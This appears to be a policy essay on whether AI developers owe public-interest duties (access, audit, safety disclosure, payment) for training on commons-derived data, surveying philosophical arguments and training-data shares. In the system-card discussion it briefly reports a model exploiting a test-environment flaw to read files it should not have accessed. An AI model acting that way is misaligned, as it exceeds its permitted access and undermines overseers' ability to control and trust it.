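# Public-interest obligations for AI systems built from commons-derived data

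## What commons-derived data are and which duties are proposed

Much of the data used to train large AI models is text, images and code that people made and shared. Since about 2023, researchers and campaigners have asked whether the companies that build the models therefore have public-interest obligations. These are legal duties that a company owes to the public, usually in return for a privilege, money or the use of a shared resource. American broadcasters, who hold licences to use the airwaves, have long had such duties. For AI developers, the shared resource would be the digital commons, meaning the online knowledge, culture and software that many people make, share and maintain. Wikipedia and open-source code are the standard examples.

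### How a model learns from its data

A large language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. The formula 2x + 5 has two, the 2 and the 5, and changing either gives a different answer for the same x. A modern model has billions, called weights. They start out random, as the U.S. Copyright Office explained in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), so the model's output is meaningless at first. Each training step gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the right one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the result.

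In pre-training, the main stage, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The correct answer is the token the human author wrote. Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to capture grammar, facts and styles of reasoning. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. In post-training, the developer refines the model with narrower datasets, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Synthetic data, which AI models generate, increasingly replace human labour at this stage. Finally, the developer either publishes the weights for anyone to download or keeps them and sells access.

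Developers start with web pages when they assemble pre-training data. The researchers' guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly archives billions of web pages, as a main source. Developers add code from the hosting site GitHub, digitised books and academic papers. OpenAI's GPT-3 established this approach in 2020, with 300 billion training tokens. *Common Corpus* (2025) reports that by 2025 even Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, had been trained on 36 trillion.

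Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, now draw on more than the web. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure under EU rules, Anthropic reported training its model Claude Opus 5 on more than ten trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. The sources include Common Crawl, pages that Anthropic's own crawler collected between March 2024 and July 2026, commercially licensed datasets, other private datasets, chats from users who allowed it, synthetic data and physical texts. Anthropic did not report how much of the data came from each source, so outsiders can tell that the model was trained on material from the open web, but not whether that material makes up most of the training data or a small part.

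### Four kinds of source

Commons-derived data are training data from the public domain, openly licensed works, government and publicly funded material, or other content that anyone can access on the web. Participants in the debate often group these sources together, although their legal status differs.

Public-domain works carry no copyright, because the term has expired, the law never protected them, or the owner gave up the rights. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte training set built only from public-domain and openly licensed text. Its public-domain material includes American books from before 1929, court decisions, millions of patents, and the chat logs of a software community. Anyone may use these works without permission or royalties.

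An openly licensed work has an owner, who has given everyone permission in advance to use, change and share it for any purpose. Examples include Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and open-source software. Licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation do not count as open under the definition that Kandpal and colleagues follow, but an open licence can still set conditions. CC BY, a licence from the nonprofit Creative Commons, requires reusers to credit the author, and CC BY-SA also requires them to share adaptations on the same terms. It is doubtful how far these conditions bind a company that trains a model. According to Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026), in many cases they do not apply to AI training at all, and in some countries broad copyright exceptions make the training lawful whatever the licence requires.

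Government and publicly funded material is paid for by the public, but its legal status varies. Text by US federal employees is in the public domain. The UK Parliament publishes its debates under an open licence. The websites of American states and cities may be neither in the public domain nor under any licence. The open training set *MixtureVitae* (2025) nevertheless includes about 11 billion tokens from such non-federal sites, on the argument that governments normally intend their pages for the public. A keyword filter removed pages with notices such as "All Rights Reserved". Open-access mandates put many research papers under open licences, but public funding does not by itself put an article in the public domain.

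Copyright still protects many pages that anyone can read, such as news stories, blogs and most forum posts. Much of the web is like this, and only a small fraction of it has an open licence. To find that fraction, Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices and then checked the thousand largest domains by hand, because a notice might cover a single photograph on an otherwise unlicensed page. *Common Corpus* notes that most web data lack the metadata to show whether they are openly licensed.

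These differences affect who could make a claim. For a novel from 1850, the only plausible claimant is the public. Volunteers who asked for credit could make a claim over a Wikipedia article, and taxpayers could make one over a government dataset. A newspaper publisher has a private right in its stories, so paying it looks more like an ordinary royalty than a public-interest obligation.

Writers also disagree about how much of this data counts as a commons. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) includes much online journalism. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies a stricter test, requiring a commons to be governed as well as open. Common Voice, a collection of speech recordings that volunteers gave to the project and dedicated to the public domain, easily meets this test. Large scraped collections look more like mere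 open access. The stricter test excludes most web text, so an argument based on the commons would cover far less of a model's training data.

### Four duties

An access duty would require a developer to let the public, researchers or rivals use its model, weights or data on stated terms. Open Future, a European think tank, recommended one in a submission to the EU on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Its proposal would require "gatekeeper" companies to give third parties access to the training data they hold.

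Auditability means that qualified outsiders can inspect a model, its data and its developer's practices, and can check claims about them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, provides a partial example. The independent evaluator METR tested the model's ability to automate AI research, and Anthropic reported the result alongside its own assessment. Full auditability would also cover the training data and how the company handles them.

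The same system card is an example of safety transparency, the disclosure of a model's dangerous capabilities, test results, safeguards and incidents. In it, Anthropic disclosed that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also reported that during outside testing the model exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have accessed. The card is more than 200 pages long but describes where the training data came from in one paragraph, so extensive safety disclosure can evidently come with very little disclosure about data.

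A return duty would require a developer to give money, data or ownership shares to those who sustain the commons or to the public. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes that companies selling access to models trained on publicly available content pay a percentage of their EU revenue into a single fund. The fund would support creators, as well as the libraries, archives and open knowledge projects that keep such content available.

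### The case as Huang and Siddarth made it in 2023

*Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, March 2023), by two researchers at the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, is an early statement of the whole argument. GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 were the obvious examples when they wrote it, and they said that hardly anyone had yet studied the risks they listed.

Huang and Siddarth divide the digital commons into two parts. The first is information that people can use and add to online, including wikis, Internet Archive snapshots, Creative Commons images, public code, Reddit discussions and news sources such as The Guardian. The second is the collective infrastructure that supports it, including internet cables, standards bodies and open-source software libraries. This definition is broad. It includes Guardian articles, which are under copyright, and Reddit,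 which is run by a company, because access to both is reasonably open, with few barriers.

There is a wrinkle in the theory. Huang and Siddarth introduced commons as resources that are rival, so that one person's use leaves less for others, as in a fishery. Later in the paper they called digital goods non-rival, and a company that copies a Wikipedia article does leave the article where it was. The harm to a digital commons therefore has to come by some route other than depletion, such as pollution or a fall in contributions. Both appear among their seven risks:

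1. Cheap, low-quality or false content fills the information sphere.
2. Personalised persuasion, disinformation and opaque decisions erode self-determination and democracy.
3. Content grows more alike, because a few models produce so much of it.
4. People lose their reasons to contribute to the open web, for instance because they ask a model and never visit the site it learned from.
5. Economic power concentrates further in the owners of expensive models.
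6. Automation makes work more precarious or replaces it.
7. Highly capable AI systems create dangers that nobody can predict.

Huang and Siddarth tied polluted information, weakened democracy, uniform content and lost contributions directly to the commons, since each affects common resources or the public sphere. They were more cautious about economic concentration and automation, which raised the question of how far using public data obliges a company to share value with the people who created the data. They left that question open. They did not tie the danger from highly capable systems to the commons, and their table of remedies does not address it. This leaves a gap in any argument for frontier oversight based on the commons, because the main purpose of such oversight is to address dangerous capabilities.

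Huang and Siddarth proposed a consortium to monitor the effects of generative models, audit them, and set standards for what companies disclose about models and datasets. Developers would fund it through memberships, with taxes or public grants as a fallback, and people from outside the industry would help set the standards so that companies could not write their own. Developers would also contribute high-quality datasets for others to use and records of how customers use their models, which a body like the US standards agency NIST could hold. Finally, people who supply data would get a stake in a model or a say in its governance. Here Huang and Siddarth had new contributions in mind, such as feedback on a chatbot's answers or a group of artists' work for fine-tuning. They did not propose shares for everyone whose pages developers had already scraped, and they noted that much web data is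 hard to trace to particular people.

They thought companies would most likely set up the consortium voluntarily and that regulation was unlikely. That guess is now dated, as Anthropic maintains a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and other regimes.

### The turn to payment

In 2023, Huang and Siddarth treated payment as one option among several and saw many problems with it. Anyone designing a tax would have to decide whether the company that trains a model pays or the one that deploys it, what to measure, and how to treat developers in other jurisdictions. That October, the Collective Intelligence Project and Creative Commons asked people at Creative Commons' global summit about AI training. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI and the Commons* describes three camps. Some wanted Creative Commons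 to keep to its core mission and advocate for noncommercial AI, some wanted it to act as a watchdog, and some wanted a share of the benefits when open works are used to train proprietary models. Creative Commons later adopted the principle that developers' gains from the commons should be "broadly shared among all contributors".

Creative Commons made its moral case most plainly in an April 2025 statement on reciprocity. It wrote that anyone who benefits from the commons and can give back should do so in whatever way is appropriate, whether through credit, support for open infrastructure, joint work on datasets, or the release of model weights. The organisation said the statement was not about policy or law, and it rejected a mandatory one-to-one exchange. Its position hardened through a year of consultation, and by April 2026 it had accepted its community's conclusion that preference signals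 without enforcement do not shift power. *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026), which Creative Commons posted the following month, treats attribution as a requirement and describes a plan for a legally enforceable tool that would let a library or archive set conditions on bulk users while exempting public-interest uses.

Part of the reason is that, according to Macpherson and Tumadóttir, the bargain in which platforms gave creators and publishers acknowledgement and visitors in return for using their content has broken down. Meanwhile, the organisations that host the commons pay for the bandwidth that AI crawlers consume, and *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) suggests that they may in effect be subsidising AI developers.

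Open Future's levy addresses several of the objections from 2023. Companies that sell access to models would pay it on their EU revenue, regardless of where they are based or where they trained the model. Mistral, a French developer, had called for a European content levy earlier in 2026. But Open Future's scheme has moved some way from repaying a debt to the commons towards collective payment for copyright. The larger part of the fund would go to creators and rightholders, in exchange for an end to individual opt-outs from training on public content, and a smaller fixed share would go to the stewards of public content.

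### Two questions

Whether using the commons creates a duty is a question of fairness and permission. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) describes AI companies as "incomparable defectors", who take from a shared resource at industrial scale in the hope of trillions in revenue. It also gives the counterargument that models produce new material that can enter the commons, including advanced mathematics, and that their makers might resemble fertiliser companies, which sell a product that raises everyone's yield. A defender of the developers can add that an open licence or an expired copyright permits the use. Anyone who claims a duty then has to explain why a use that the law and the owner allow would create one.

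Even if using the commons creates a duty, it may not be the right basis for overseeing frontier developers. Every duty needs a trigger, the fact that brings a developer under it. Kandpal and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models entirely on public-domain and openly licensed text. These models perform about as well as Meta's 2023 models of the same size, which are far from today's frontier. A duty triggered by use of the commons would clearly apply to Kandpal and colleagues. But a frontier developer that shifted towards licensed and synthetic data could have a weaker link to the commons with each new model, even as its models grew more dangerous. How serious this objection is depends on how much frontier training data still comes from the commons, and on whether a trigger such as computing power or revenue would better identify the dangerous cases.

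## Philosophical arguments for and against a duty

### Commons theory

Arguments about the digital commons borrow much of their language from research on shared natural resources. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture open to everyone and asked what a herdsman gains by adding one more animal. The herdsman keeps all the proceeds, but everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. Suppose the animal is worth 1 to its owner and does damage of 2, which ten herdsmen bear equally. The owner gains 0.8 overall, while the group as a whole loses 1. Each herdsman has the same reason to keep adding animals until they have ruined the pasture.

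Hardin saw pollution as the same problem in reverse, because a polluter's share of the damage is smaller than the cost of cleaning up. Nobody can fence the air like a pasture, so he thought pollution called for laws or taxes. He described the remedy as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". He said people accept compulsory taxes because voluntary ones would favour those without a conscience.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users had avoided this outcome. In *An Overview of the Knowledge Commons*, Hess and Ostrom (2007) list four mistakes in Hardin's story. He was really describing open access, where nobody manages the resource. He assumed that users hardly communicate, and that they act only in their immediate self-interest. He also offered just two remedies, private ownership and government control, although users often make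 and enforce rules themselves. Hardin later narrowed the claim, writing in an article for Econlib that an "unmanaged commons" ends in ruin when wealth is limited and desires are unlimited.

Ostrom found no single set of rules that went with success. But most of the systems that lasted had eight features, which the failed ones lacked. She called them design principles:

- The resource and its group of users have clear boundaries.
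- The rules suit local needs and conditions.
- Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
- Outside authorities respect the group's right to make its own rules.
- Members monitor each other's behaviour.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences.
- Members can settle disputes cheaply.
- Larger systems organise these tasks in nested layers.

Hess and Ostrom cautioned that the principles came from small, homogeneous systems, and they left open whether something as large as the knowledge commons follows them. Wikipedia has rules and penalties for its editors, but these hardly apply to a company that only downloads the articles. The principles are also findings about what makes a commons last, so showing that an outsider who benefits from one owes it anything requires a further moral premise.

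### What copying leaves behind

Economists classify goods by how hard it is to exclude people from them and by how much one person's use reduces what is left for others. An open-sea fishery is a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep boats out and every catch leaves fewer fish. It is also hard to keep people from using knowledge, but their use leaves no less for others. Hess and Ostrom note that useful knowledge does more good the more people share it. Peter Levine quotes Thomas Jefferson's earlier observation that an idea can pass to a new person without lessening the first person's share.

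In Hardin's example of a shared pasture, each added animal leaves less grass for the others. His reasoning does not apply to a crawler that copies an encyclopedia, because copying does not use the encyclopedia up. This complicates the claim that developers "take" from the commons.

Copying material from a commons leaves the material intact but can still wear down the system that produces and delivers it. Hess and Ostrom's *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (2003) distinguishes a resource system, such as a fish stock, from the units it yields, such as individual fish. For Wikipedia, the units are the articles, and the system is the servers that deliver them and the people who write and correct them.

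Server capacity is rival because capacity used to answer crawlers is unavailable to readers. Invest in Open Infrastructure, a nonprofit that studies the funding of open research tools, reports that many small collections lack the money to keep adding servers and engineers. Upkeep is also a weak point because, as Hess and Ostrom point out in their earlier paper, nobody has an incentive to invest in a resource that anyone can use. They class the public domain as open access by deliberate policy. Attention is rival too, because a reader who gets an answer from a chatbot may never see the source page or its request for donations and new editors.

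Willingness to contribute may be the most fragile part of the system. According to research that Invest in Open Infrastructure cites, scholars who share data work in something like a gift economy and expect credit and some return. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* describes the commons as a practice of making and maintaining things, which lasts only as long as people keep doing it. How much AI has damaged people's willingness to contribute, or the commons itself, is an empirical question.

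A duty based only on the damage a developer does to the commons would be modest. The developer would owe the maintainers roughly the cost of that damage, and might owe nothing if it crawled their sites without overloading them and sent readers back to them. Larger duties need an argument that goes beyond compensation for damage.

### Fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic statement of the principle of fair play in 1955, and John Rawls later adopted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* describes the principle as a rule against free riding. When people restrict their own liberty to run a joint enterprise, those who benefit must accept similar restrictions. Philosophers mainly use it to explain why citizens should obey the law. Applied to developers, it runs:

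1. Those who benefit from a fair cooperative practice owe the other participants a fair share of its burdens.
2. The people who build and maintain the digital commons run such a practice.
3. Developers benefit from it.
4. Developers do not bear a fair share of its burdens.
5. So developers owe the participants a contribution.

The best-known objection to premise 1 is Robert Nozick's. He imagines that your neighbours set up a public entertainment system and assign every adult a day to run it. You have enjoyed some of the broadcasts but never agreed to take part. Nozick thought you plainly had no duty to take your turn, because people cannot place you under an obligation by giving you benefits you didn't ask for.

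The objection has little force against developers, who sought out their benefits by writing crawlers, collecting billions of pages and filtering them for quality. A. John Simmons, a critic of the fair-play principle, distinguishes receiving a benefit from accepting it. He allows that people can acquire a duty by taking benefits they know a cooperative scheme provides, if those benefits seem worth the burdens. AI companies know that volunteers write Wikipedia, so they meet the knowledge condition more clearly than most citizens do in relation to the state. Whether the benefits seem worth the burdens to them depends on how much the duty would require.

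Premise 2 is the weaker one. The Wealth of the Commons' *Constructing Commons in the Cultural Environment* defines a commons as a regime for managing a resource, such as a pool in which patent owners license their inventions to one another. Wikipedia and the larger open-source projects fit that description. Neither a forgotten blog nor a novel from 1850 does, and the novel's author was not restricting anyone's liberty for the sake of a joint project. Simmons doubts that even a modern state is close-knit enough to be a cooperative enterprise, and the open web is looser than any state. Botero Arcila's *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data?* describes a lawsuit in which the New York Times has accused developers of free riding, but the newspaper is a business defending its own investment. Fair play therefore applies to an important part of commons-derived data but not to most of the web.

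A developer could also accept the duty and choose how to meet it. Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, discusses John, a runner who benefits when his neighbours clean the local paths. John refuses to help but bakes them cakes every week, which seems fair enough. A company might likewise say that its free chatbot or published weights are a fair return. Klosko replies that the return must be proportionate to others' sacrifices, and that people tend to overrate their own contributions. A group that can exclude the beneficiary can bargain over what he owes. Otherwise he has more freedom to choose, unless the good is one that people cannot live decently without, such as national defence. In that case, Klosko argues, a democratic vote should fix the contribution and everyone must comply.

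Klosko treats the American broadcaster National Public Radio as a case where a fixed payment is hard to justify, because listeners value it differently and could live without it. Wikipedia is similar in some ways, including its appeals for donations. But a developer differs from a listener who says the programmes are worth little, because it has revenue and chose the data because they improved its product. Fair play therefore gives a reasonable case for some return to the maintainers, but a much weaker one for any particular sum.

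### Locke's proviso and enclosure

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people can come to own part of what was common by mixing their labour with it, as a farmer does by clearing and planting land. He attached a condition, now known as the Lockean proviso. There must be "enough, and as good, left in common for others". The argument against developers would be:

1. People may turn common material into private property only if they leave enough and as good for others.
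2. Developers turn common material into private models.
3. In doing so they fail to leave enough and as good.
4. So they must either open the models to others or make up the loss.

Premise 3 looks false because data are non-rival, so developers leave all of the original material in place. The premise becomes plausible only if "as good" covers later effects, such as websites closing to the public or volunteers giving up. Whether those effects violate the proviso then depends largely on the baseline used for comparison. On Nozick's reading, the proviso is violated only if someone ends up worse off, so there would be no violation if people are better off with both chatbots and a thinner Wikipedia than they were before.

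Locke's emphasis on labour can also support the contributors. *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024) concludes that image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft, and that many other AI applications do too if the argument is right. That would be a serious wrong to particular artists and writers, who could claim consent or payment for themselves, but a public-interest obligation would need a further argument. *The AI Copyright Trap* (2025) challenges the move from labour and value to ownership. It rejects the belief that every valuable text must carry a private right, which it calls the "if value, then right" fallacy.

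An older version of the complaint concerns enclosure, in which English landowners fenced fields that villagers had farmed and grazed together. The law professor James Boyle, who edited the 2003 law journal issue *The Public Domain*, argued that the growth of intellectual property was a second enclosure movement, fencing off ideas and facts that had been free to all.

Developers restrict access to proprietary models, but Wikipedia remains open to everyone. A new right to control training would also be an awkward remedy for developers' critics to propose, since it would extend private ownership over material that people can now use freely, and Boyle argued against extensions of that kind.

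Hess and Ostrom suggest a version of the argument that fits AI better. A new technology can let people capture a free public good, which then becomes a resource that someone has to manage. By December 2025, about 5.6 million websites had blocked OpenAI's crawler, according to Invest in Open Infrastructure, and crude blocks also shut out archivists and researchers. The sites restrict access in response to the crawlers, but the public still loses it. The natural remedy would be wider access to data or models, perhaps with payment for the damage.

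### Inherited knowledge

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, argued in 2000 that people in rich countries earn most of their income from a shared stock of knowledge and institutions. Comparing rich countries with poor ones, he put the share at about 90 percent and used it to defend a basic income paid for by taxes. Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly made a similar case in their 2008 book *Unjust Deserts*, which treats accumulated knowledge as an inheritance belonging to society. Their reasoning extends easily to AI:

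1. People deserve income only so far as they produced what earned it.
2. Most of the value of an AI model comes from knowledge that earlier generations built up.
3. Nobody alive today produced that knowledge, so no private person deserves the income from it.
4. Income that no private person deserves should go to the public.
5. So the public should receive a large part of what developers earn.

This argument covers the material that the fair play argument leaves out, including the novel from 1850. It also applies unusually well to AI, because a language model learns directly from the written record. *Private Law Design for New Technology*, which draws on the law of unjust enrichment, likewise describes generative AI as standing on the shoulders of past creators.

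But chip factories, hospitals and bakeries also rest on inherited knowledge. Simon accordingly proposed taxing income in general. A special duty on AI developers would need some reason to think they draw more on the inheritance than other businesses do, or return less. Premise 4 is also open to doubt. If nobody has earned the income from calculus, it may follow that everyone should be free to use calculus and keep what they make with it.

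### Henry George and value that a community creates

The nineteenth-century American economist Henry George wanted to tax the value of land. A vacant lot in a growing city becomes more valuable because other people build streets, shops and schools around it, while its owner does nothing. Chan and Bradley (2023), in *Reclaiming the digital commons*, quote George's description of land value as "a value created by the community" and apply it to training data, which they call both a natural heritage and a common creation. In outline:

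1. A community may collect value that it created and that a private owner did not.
2. The community created the digital commons.
3. Part of what developers earn is the value of the digital commons.
4. So the community may collect that part.

George's approach is less demanding for the developer than the argument from inheritance. A landowner who builds a house keeps the income from the house and pays tax only on the land. A developer would likewise keep the return on its engineering. The state would not need to own the data, whose ownership is a separate legal matter.

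Land earns rent because it is scarce and its owner can keep others off it, as a broadcaster's licence keeps others off a frequency. The comparison fails because anyone can download Wikipedia. If ten companies train on the same free text and compete for customers, competition should turn the value of that text into lower prices instead of profit. Any remaining profit would come from things that rivals lack, such as chips, skilled staff and private data. Premise 3 is therefore doubtful in a competitive market.

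The comparison with land rent is more convincing where a developer has nearly exclusive use of the data. A company that copied millions of sites before they blocked crawlers has a collection that a newcomer cannot now gather in the same way, and part of its value looks like land rent. A levy based on Henry George's principles would tax this advantage, which an economist would have to estimate separately from the developer's total revenue.

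### The library analogy

Some writers ask for access to the models instead of a share of the profits. Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* that AI should be open to all, as libraries are. They say the public produced most of the training data. They take the expiry of patents and copyrights as a sign that knowledge ultimately belongs to everyone, an idea that public libraries put into practice for people who cannot afford books. In their view, charging for AI privatises the benefits of public knowledge. They would make access a civil right and allocate use of the models by explicit fairness rules, within energy limits.

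Libraries, however, buy many of their books, commonly with taxpayers' money. The fact that writers learn from earlier books does not entitle libraries to free copies. The analogy therefore supports public spending on AI access at least as well as it supports a duty on developers. The expiry of copyright also gives little support for such a duty, because it frees the old work but still lets anyone who makes something new from it charge for the result. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* gives the example of a film about Sherlock Holmes, which exploits the commons for profit without scandal.

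Crowcroft and colleagues acknowledge that cost is another difference. A library book costs little to lend again, but every answer from a model uses computing power and electricity. They illustrate the problem with 1.47 billion phone users who each send 60 requests a second, or about 88 billion requests a second worldwide. That rate per person is far above ordinary use, so the example shows only that demand could exceed supply. Still, a right to something that costs money to run needs a limit and someone to pay for it, and the origin of the data does not settle who should pay.

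The strongest argument for a duty withstands these objections. If people need AI to study, find work or deal with public offices, those who cannot pay will fall behind. This would be equally true if developers had bought all their training data, so the argument rests mainly on need and only secondarily on the use of the commons.

### Accountability for power

The last argument concerns what developers can do to people, whatever they trained on:

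1. Those who hold power that can seriously harm others owe them an account of how they use it.
2. Frontier developers hold power of this kind.
3. Nobody can judge their use of it without knowing what the models can do, how the developers tested them and what has gone wrong.
4. So frontier developers must disclose those facts and let qualified outsiders check them.

Huang and Siddarth supply some early evidence for premise 2. They noted that small teams decide what a model will refuse to discuss, with little outside participation, and that the filters on Meta's science model Galactica had blocked legitimate research on race and AIDS. The stakes have since grown to include help with chemical and biological weapons, as Anthropic acknowledges in its system card.

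A critic might answer that customers can hold a company to account by leaving. That works when a chatbot's filters are irritating, but the victims of a weapon may never have been customers. A more practical worry is that publishing the details of a dangerous capability could help someone use it, so there is reason to show some results only to regulators or vetted evaluators. Premise 1 also needs a threshold, since nearly every business can harm someone. This suggests a threshold based on capability, or on a proxy such as computing power.

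None of the three premises is about data, so a company that trained a dangerous model entirely on synthetic and licensed text would owe the same disclosure. Training on the commons can add to the grievance because, as Chan and Bradley observe, people helped to create the AI that threatens their jobs. But someone who has never posted online has as strong an interest as any Wikipedia editor in knowing whether a model can help build a weapon.

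### Four objections

An objection to such a duty is that everyone builds on shared knowledge, and novelists are not charged for what they learn from other novelists. One reply is that scale matters. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* argues that any semblance of consent disappears when language models draw on the commons at industrial scale. *Inspirational responsibility, intellectual property, and AI training* (2026) argues that society may restrict training without restricting human learning, because human creators can be held responsible for how they engage with other people's work and AI models cannot. But the company that trains the model can be held responsible, which weakens this argument. Scale does matter to the argument from fair play, since one reader puts no strain on a server and many crawlers may. The objection largely succeeds against the argument from inheritance.

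Developers can also argue that users already benefit. Huang and Siddarth accept that users probably get more value from the models than they pay for, and some of those users contributed to the commons. But a business that benefits its customers still owes its suppliers, as a baker still has to pay for flour. The beneficiaries may also not be the contributors. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes a healthcare system trained on records from public hospitals in poorer areas and then used in private clinics for wealthier patients. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which surveyed AI practitioners and the public about training without consent, suggests that the public may not think better products justify private profit from unpaid work. Still, a fair calculation of what a developer owes would have to count the benefit of a free and useful chatbot.

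The third objection is that contributors attached no conditions. Someone who releases a photograph for any use cannot complain about a use they dislike. This is hard to answer for material dedicated to the public domain, but weaker where people had a narrower purpose in mind. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) points out that volunteers for brain studies were usually told they were contributing to science or better care, with no mention of proprietary AI. Open Future's *We need frameworks that balance sharing and consent* describes newer licences that do attach conditions, including "responsible AI" terms that restrict harmful uses. Molly White, who writes a technology newsletter, warns that added restrictions defeat the purpose of a free licence and may not work anyway, since companies have trained even on fully copyrighted works.

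Permission defeats a charge of theft, but duties of fair play can arise even where use is allowed. In Klosko's example, a guest who is welcome to eat at a potluck supper still does wrong by bringing nothing. The comparison holds only if the guests understood that everyone was to bring something. Readers of Wikipedia have never had that understanding, and the two sides dispute whether companies should have had it.

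A final objection is that engineering may add most of the value, since thousands of companies could download the same public text and only a few have built frontier models. That difference shows why one developer does better than another, but not how much of a model's total value comes from the data, because data and engineering are each useless here without the other. Suppose a model is worth 100 and is worth nothing if either is missing. Removing either one loses 100, so the two contributions add up to 200. The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, averages what each factor adds over every order in which they could be added, and gives 50 to each. If computing power counts as a third necessary factor, each gets a third. The share owed to the commons thus depends on how one divides up the inputs, which the facts alone do not settle. The objection does limit a return duty, however,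 because a claim to the whole value would be as arbitrary as a claim to none.

### Which duties the arguments would support

Even a successful argument may support only one kind of duty. Fair play and George's argument support a duty to pay, Locke's proviso supports mainly a duty to provide access, and any of the three could justify enough auditing to check what data a developer used and what it gave back. That would involve examining datasets and accounts, but not testing whether the model can design a pathogen.

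A legislature could try to close the gap by requiring safety disclosure as a condition of using the commons. Klosko describes a similar demand, in which Clara's neighbours spend a weekend trimming the trees on their street, which pleases her, and then tell her to repay them by painting the firehouse red. Even if the painting is worth no more than the trimming, Klosko thinks the demand is unfair because the neighbours chose the task without consulting her. A democratic process would remove that complaint by giving developers a hearing. But test results on biological weapons do nothing to maintain an encyclopedia, so the legislature's real reason for requiring them would be the danger, which the argument from power already covers.

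Of the arguments considered here, only the one from power directly supports safety transparency. The inheritance argument supports it indirectly in one case. If the public received its share as part-ownership of the company, it could ask about serious risks as other shareholders do. A tax or levy would not give the public that standing.

| Argument, if it succeeds | Access duty | Auditability | Safety transparency | Return duty |
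|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair play | Only as one way of giving something back | Data used and contributions made | No | Yes, to those who maintain the commons |
| Locke's proviso and enclosure | Yes, to models or data | Data used and effects on the commons | No | Yes, where others are left worse off |
| Inherited knowledge | Possibly, as a share in kind | Earnings and sources of value | Only through public ownership | Yes, to the public at large |
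| George's community-created value | No | Data used and the profit from it | No | Yes, to the public at large |
| Library analogy (Crowcroft and colleagues) | Yes, though the public may have to pay | Only to check that access is fair | No | No |
| Accountability for power | Only for evaluators and researchers | Yes, including models and safety practices | Yes | No |

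## Measurements of how much training data comes from the commons

When developers of recent models have published the full pre-training mix, web pages usually make up most of the text. The leading companies do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot say what share of their data comes from the commons. Even for a fully documented model, that share depends on what one counts.

### Models with published data

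Wikipedia's share of language models' training data has fallen because developers have added far more data from other sources. In 2018, English Wikipedia supplied three-quarters of the pre-training data for BERT, an early language model from Google, according to *WikiBERT models* (2020). Two years later, it made up 3 percent of GPT-3's training mix. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 listed the other sources as Common Crawl (60 percent), pages that Reddit users had linked to (22 percent) and books (16 percent). Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supplied 0.04 percent of the data for Olmo 3, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, or 2.5 billion of 5.9 trillion tokens, according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

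These figures understate Wikipedia's presence, because datasets derived from Common Crawl almost certainly include Wikipedia articles too, as *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (2022) points out.

Several other developers have published enough for a comparison. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives breakdowns for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and Stanford's Marin. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model whose whole training run outsiders can audit. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a Korean model, and *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) covers a European one. The table gives shares of pre-training tokens.

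| Model | Web pages | Code | Academic papers | Other, or not listed separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin, first phase | 92.6% | 6.1% | – | 1.3% |
| OPEN-1B | about 80% | – | – | about 20% |
| SmolLM3, first stage | 79.8% | 12.0% | – | 8.2% |
| Olmo 3 | 76.1% | 6.9% | 14.4% | 2.6% |
| A.X K2, first stage | 69.9% | 8.6% | 16.7% | 4.8% |
| German-English model, first phase | about 50%, partly synthetic | about 15% | – | about 35% |

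If commons-derived data includes everything publicly accessible on the web, nearly all of Olmo 3's pre-training text qualifies, since its papers and code also come from public sites. A stricter definition would require an open licence or an expired copyright. The table doesn't show how much of the text meets that definition, because the developers sorted their sources by type, not by licence. The share is probably well under half, since Kandpal and colleagues found that little of the web is openly licensed.

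Whether data counts as open also depends on when it was collected. *FlexOlmo* (2025), an experiment in training on datasets that their owners keep closed, used Reddit posts that anyone could download until Reddit changed its policy in 2023. A developer who wanted the same posts today would need Reddit's agreement.

### What the leading developers disclose

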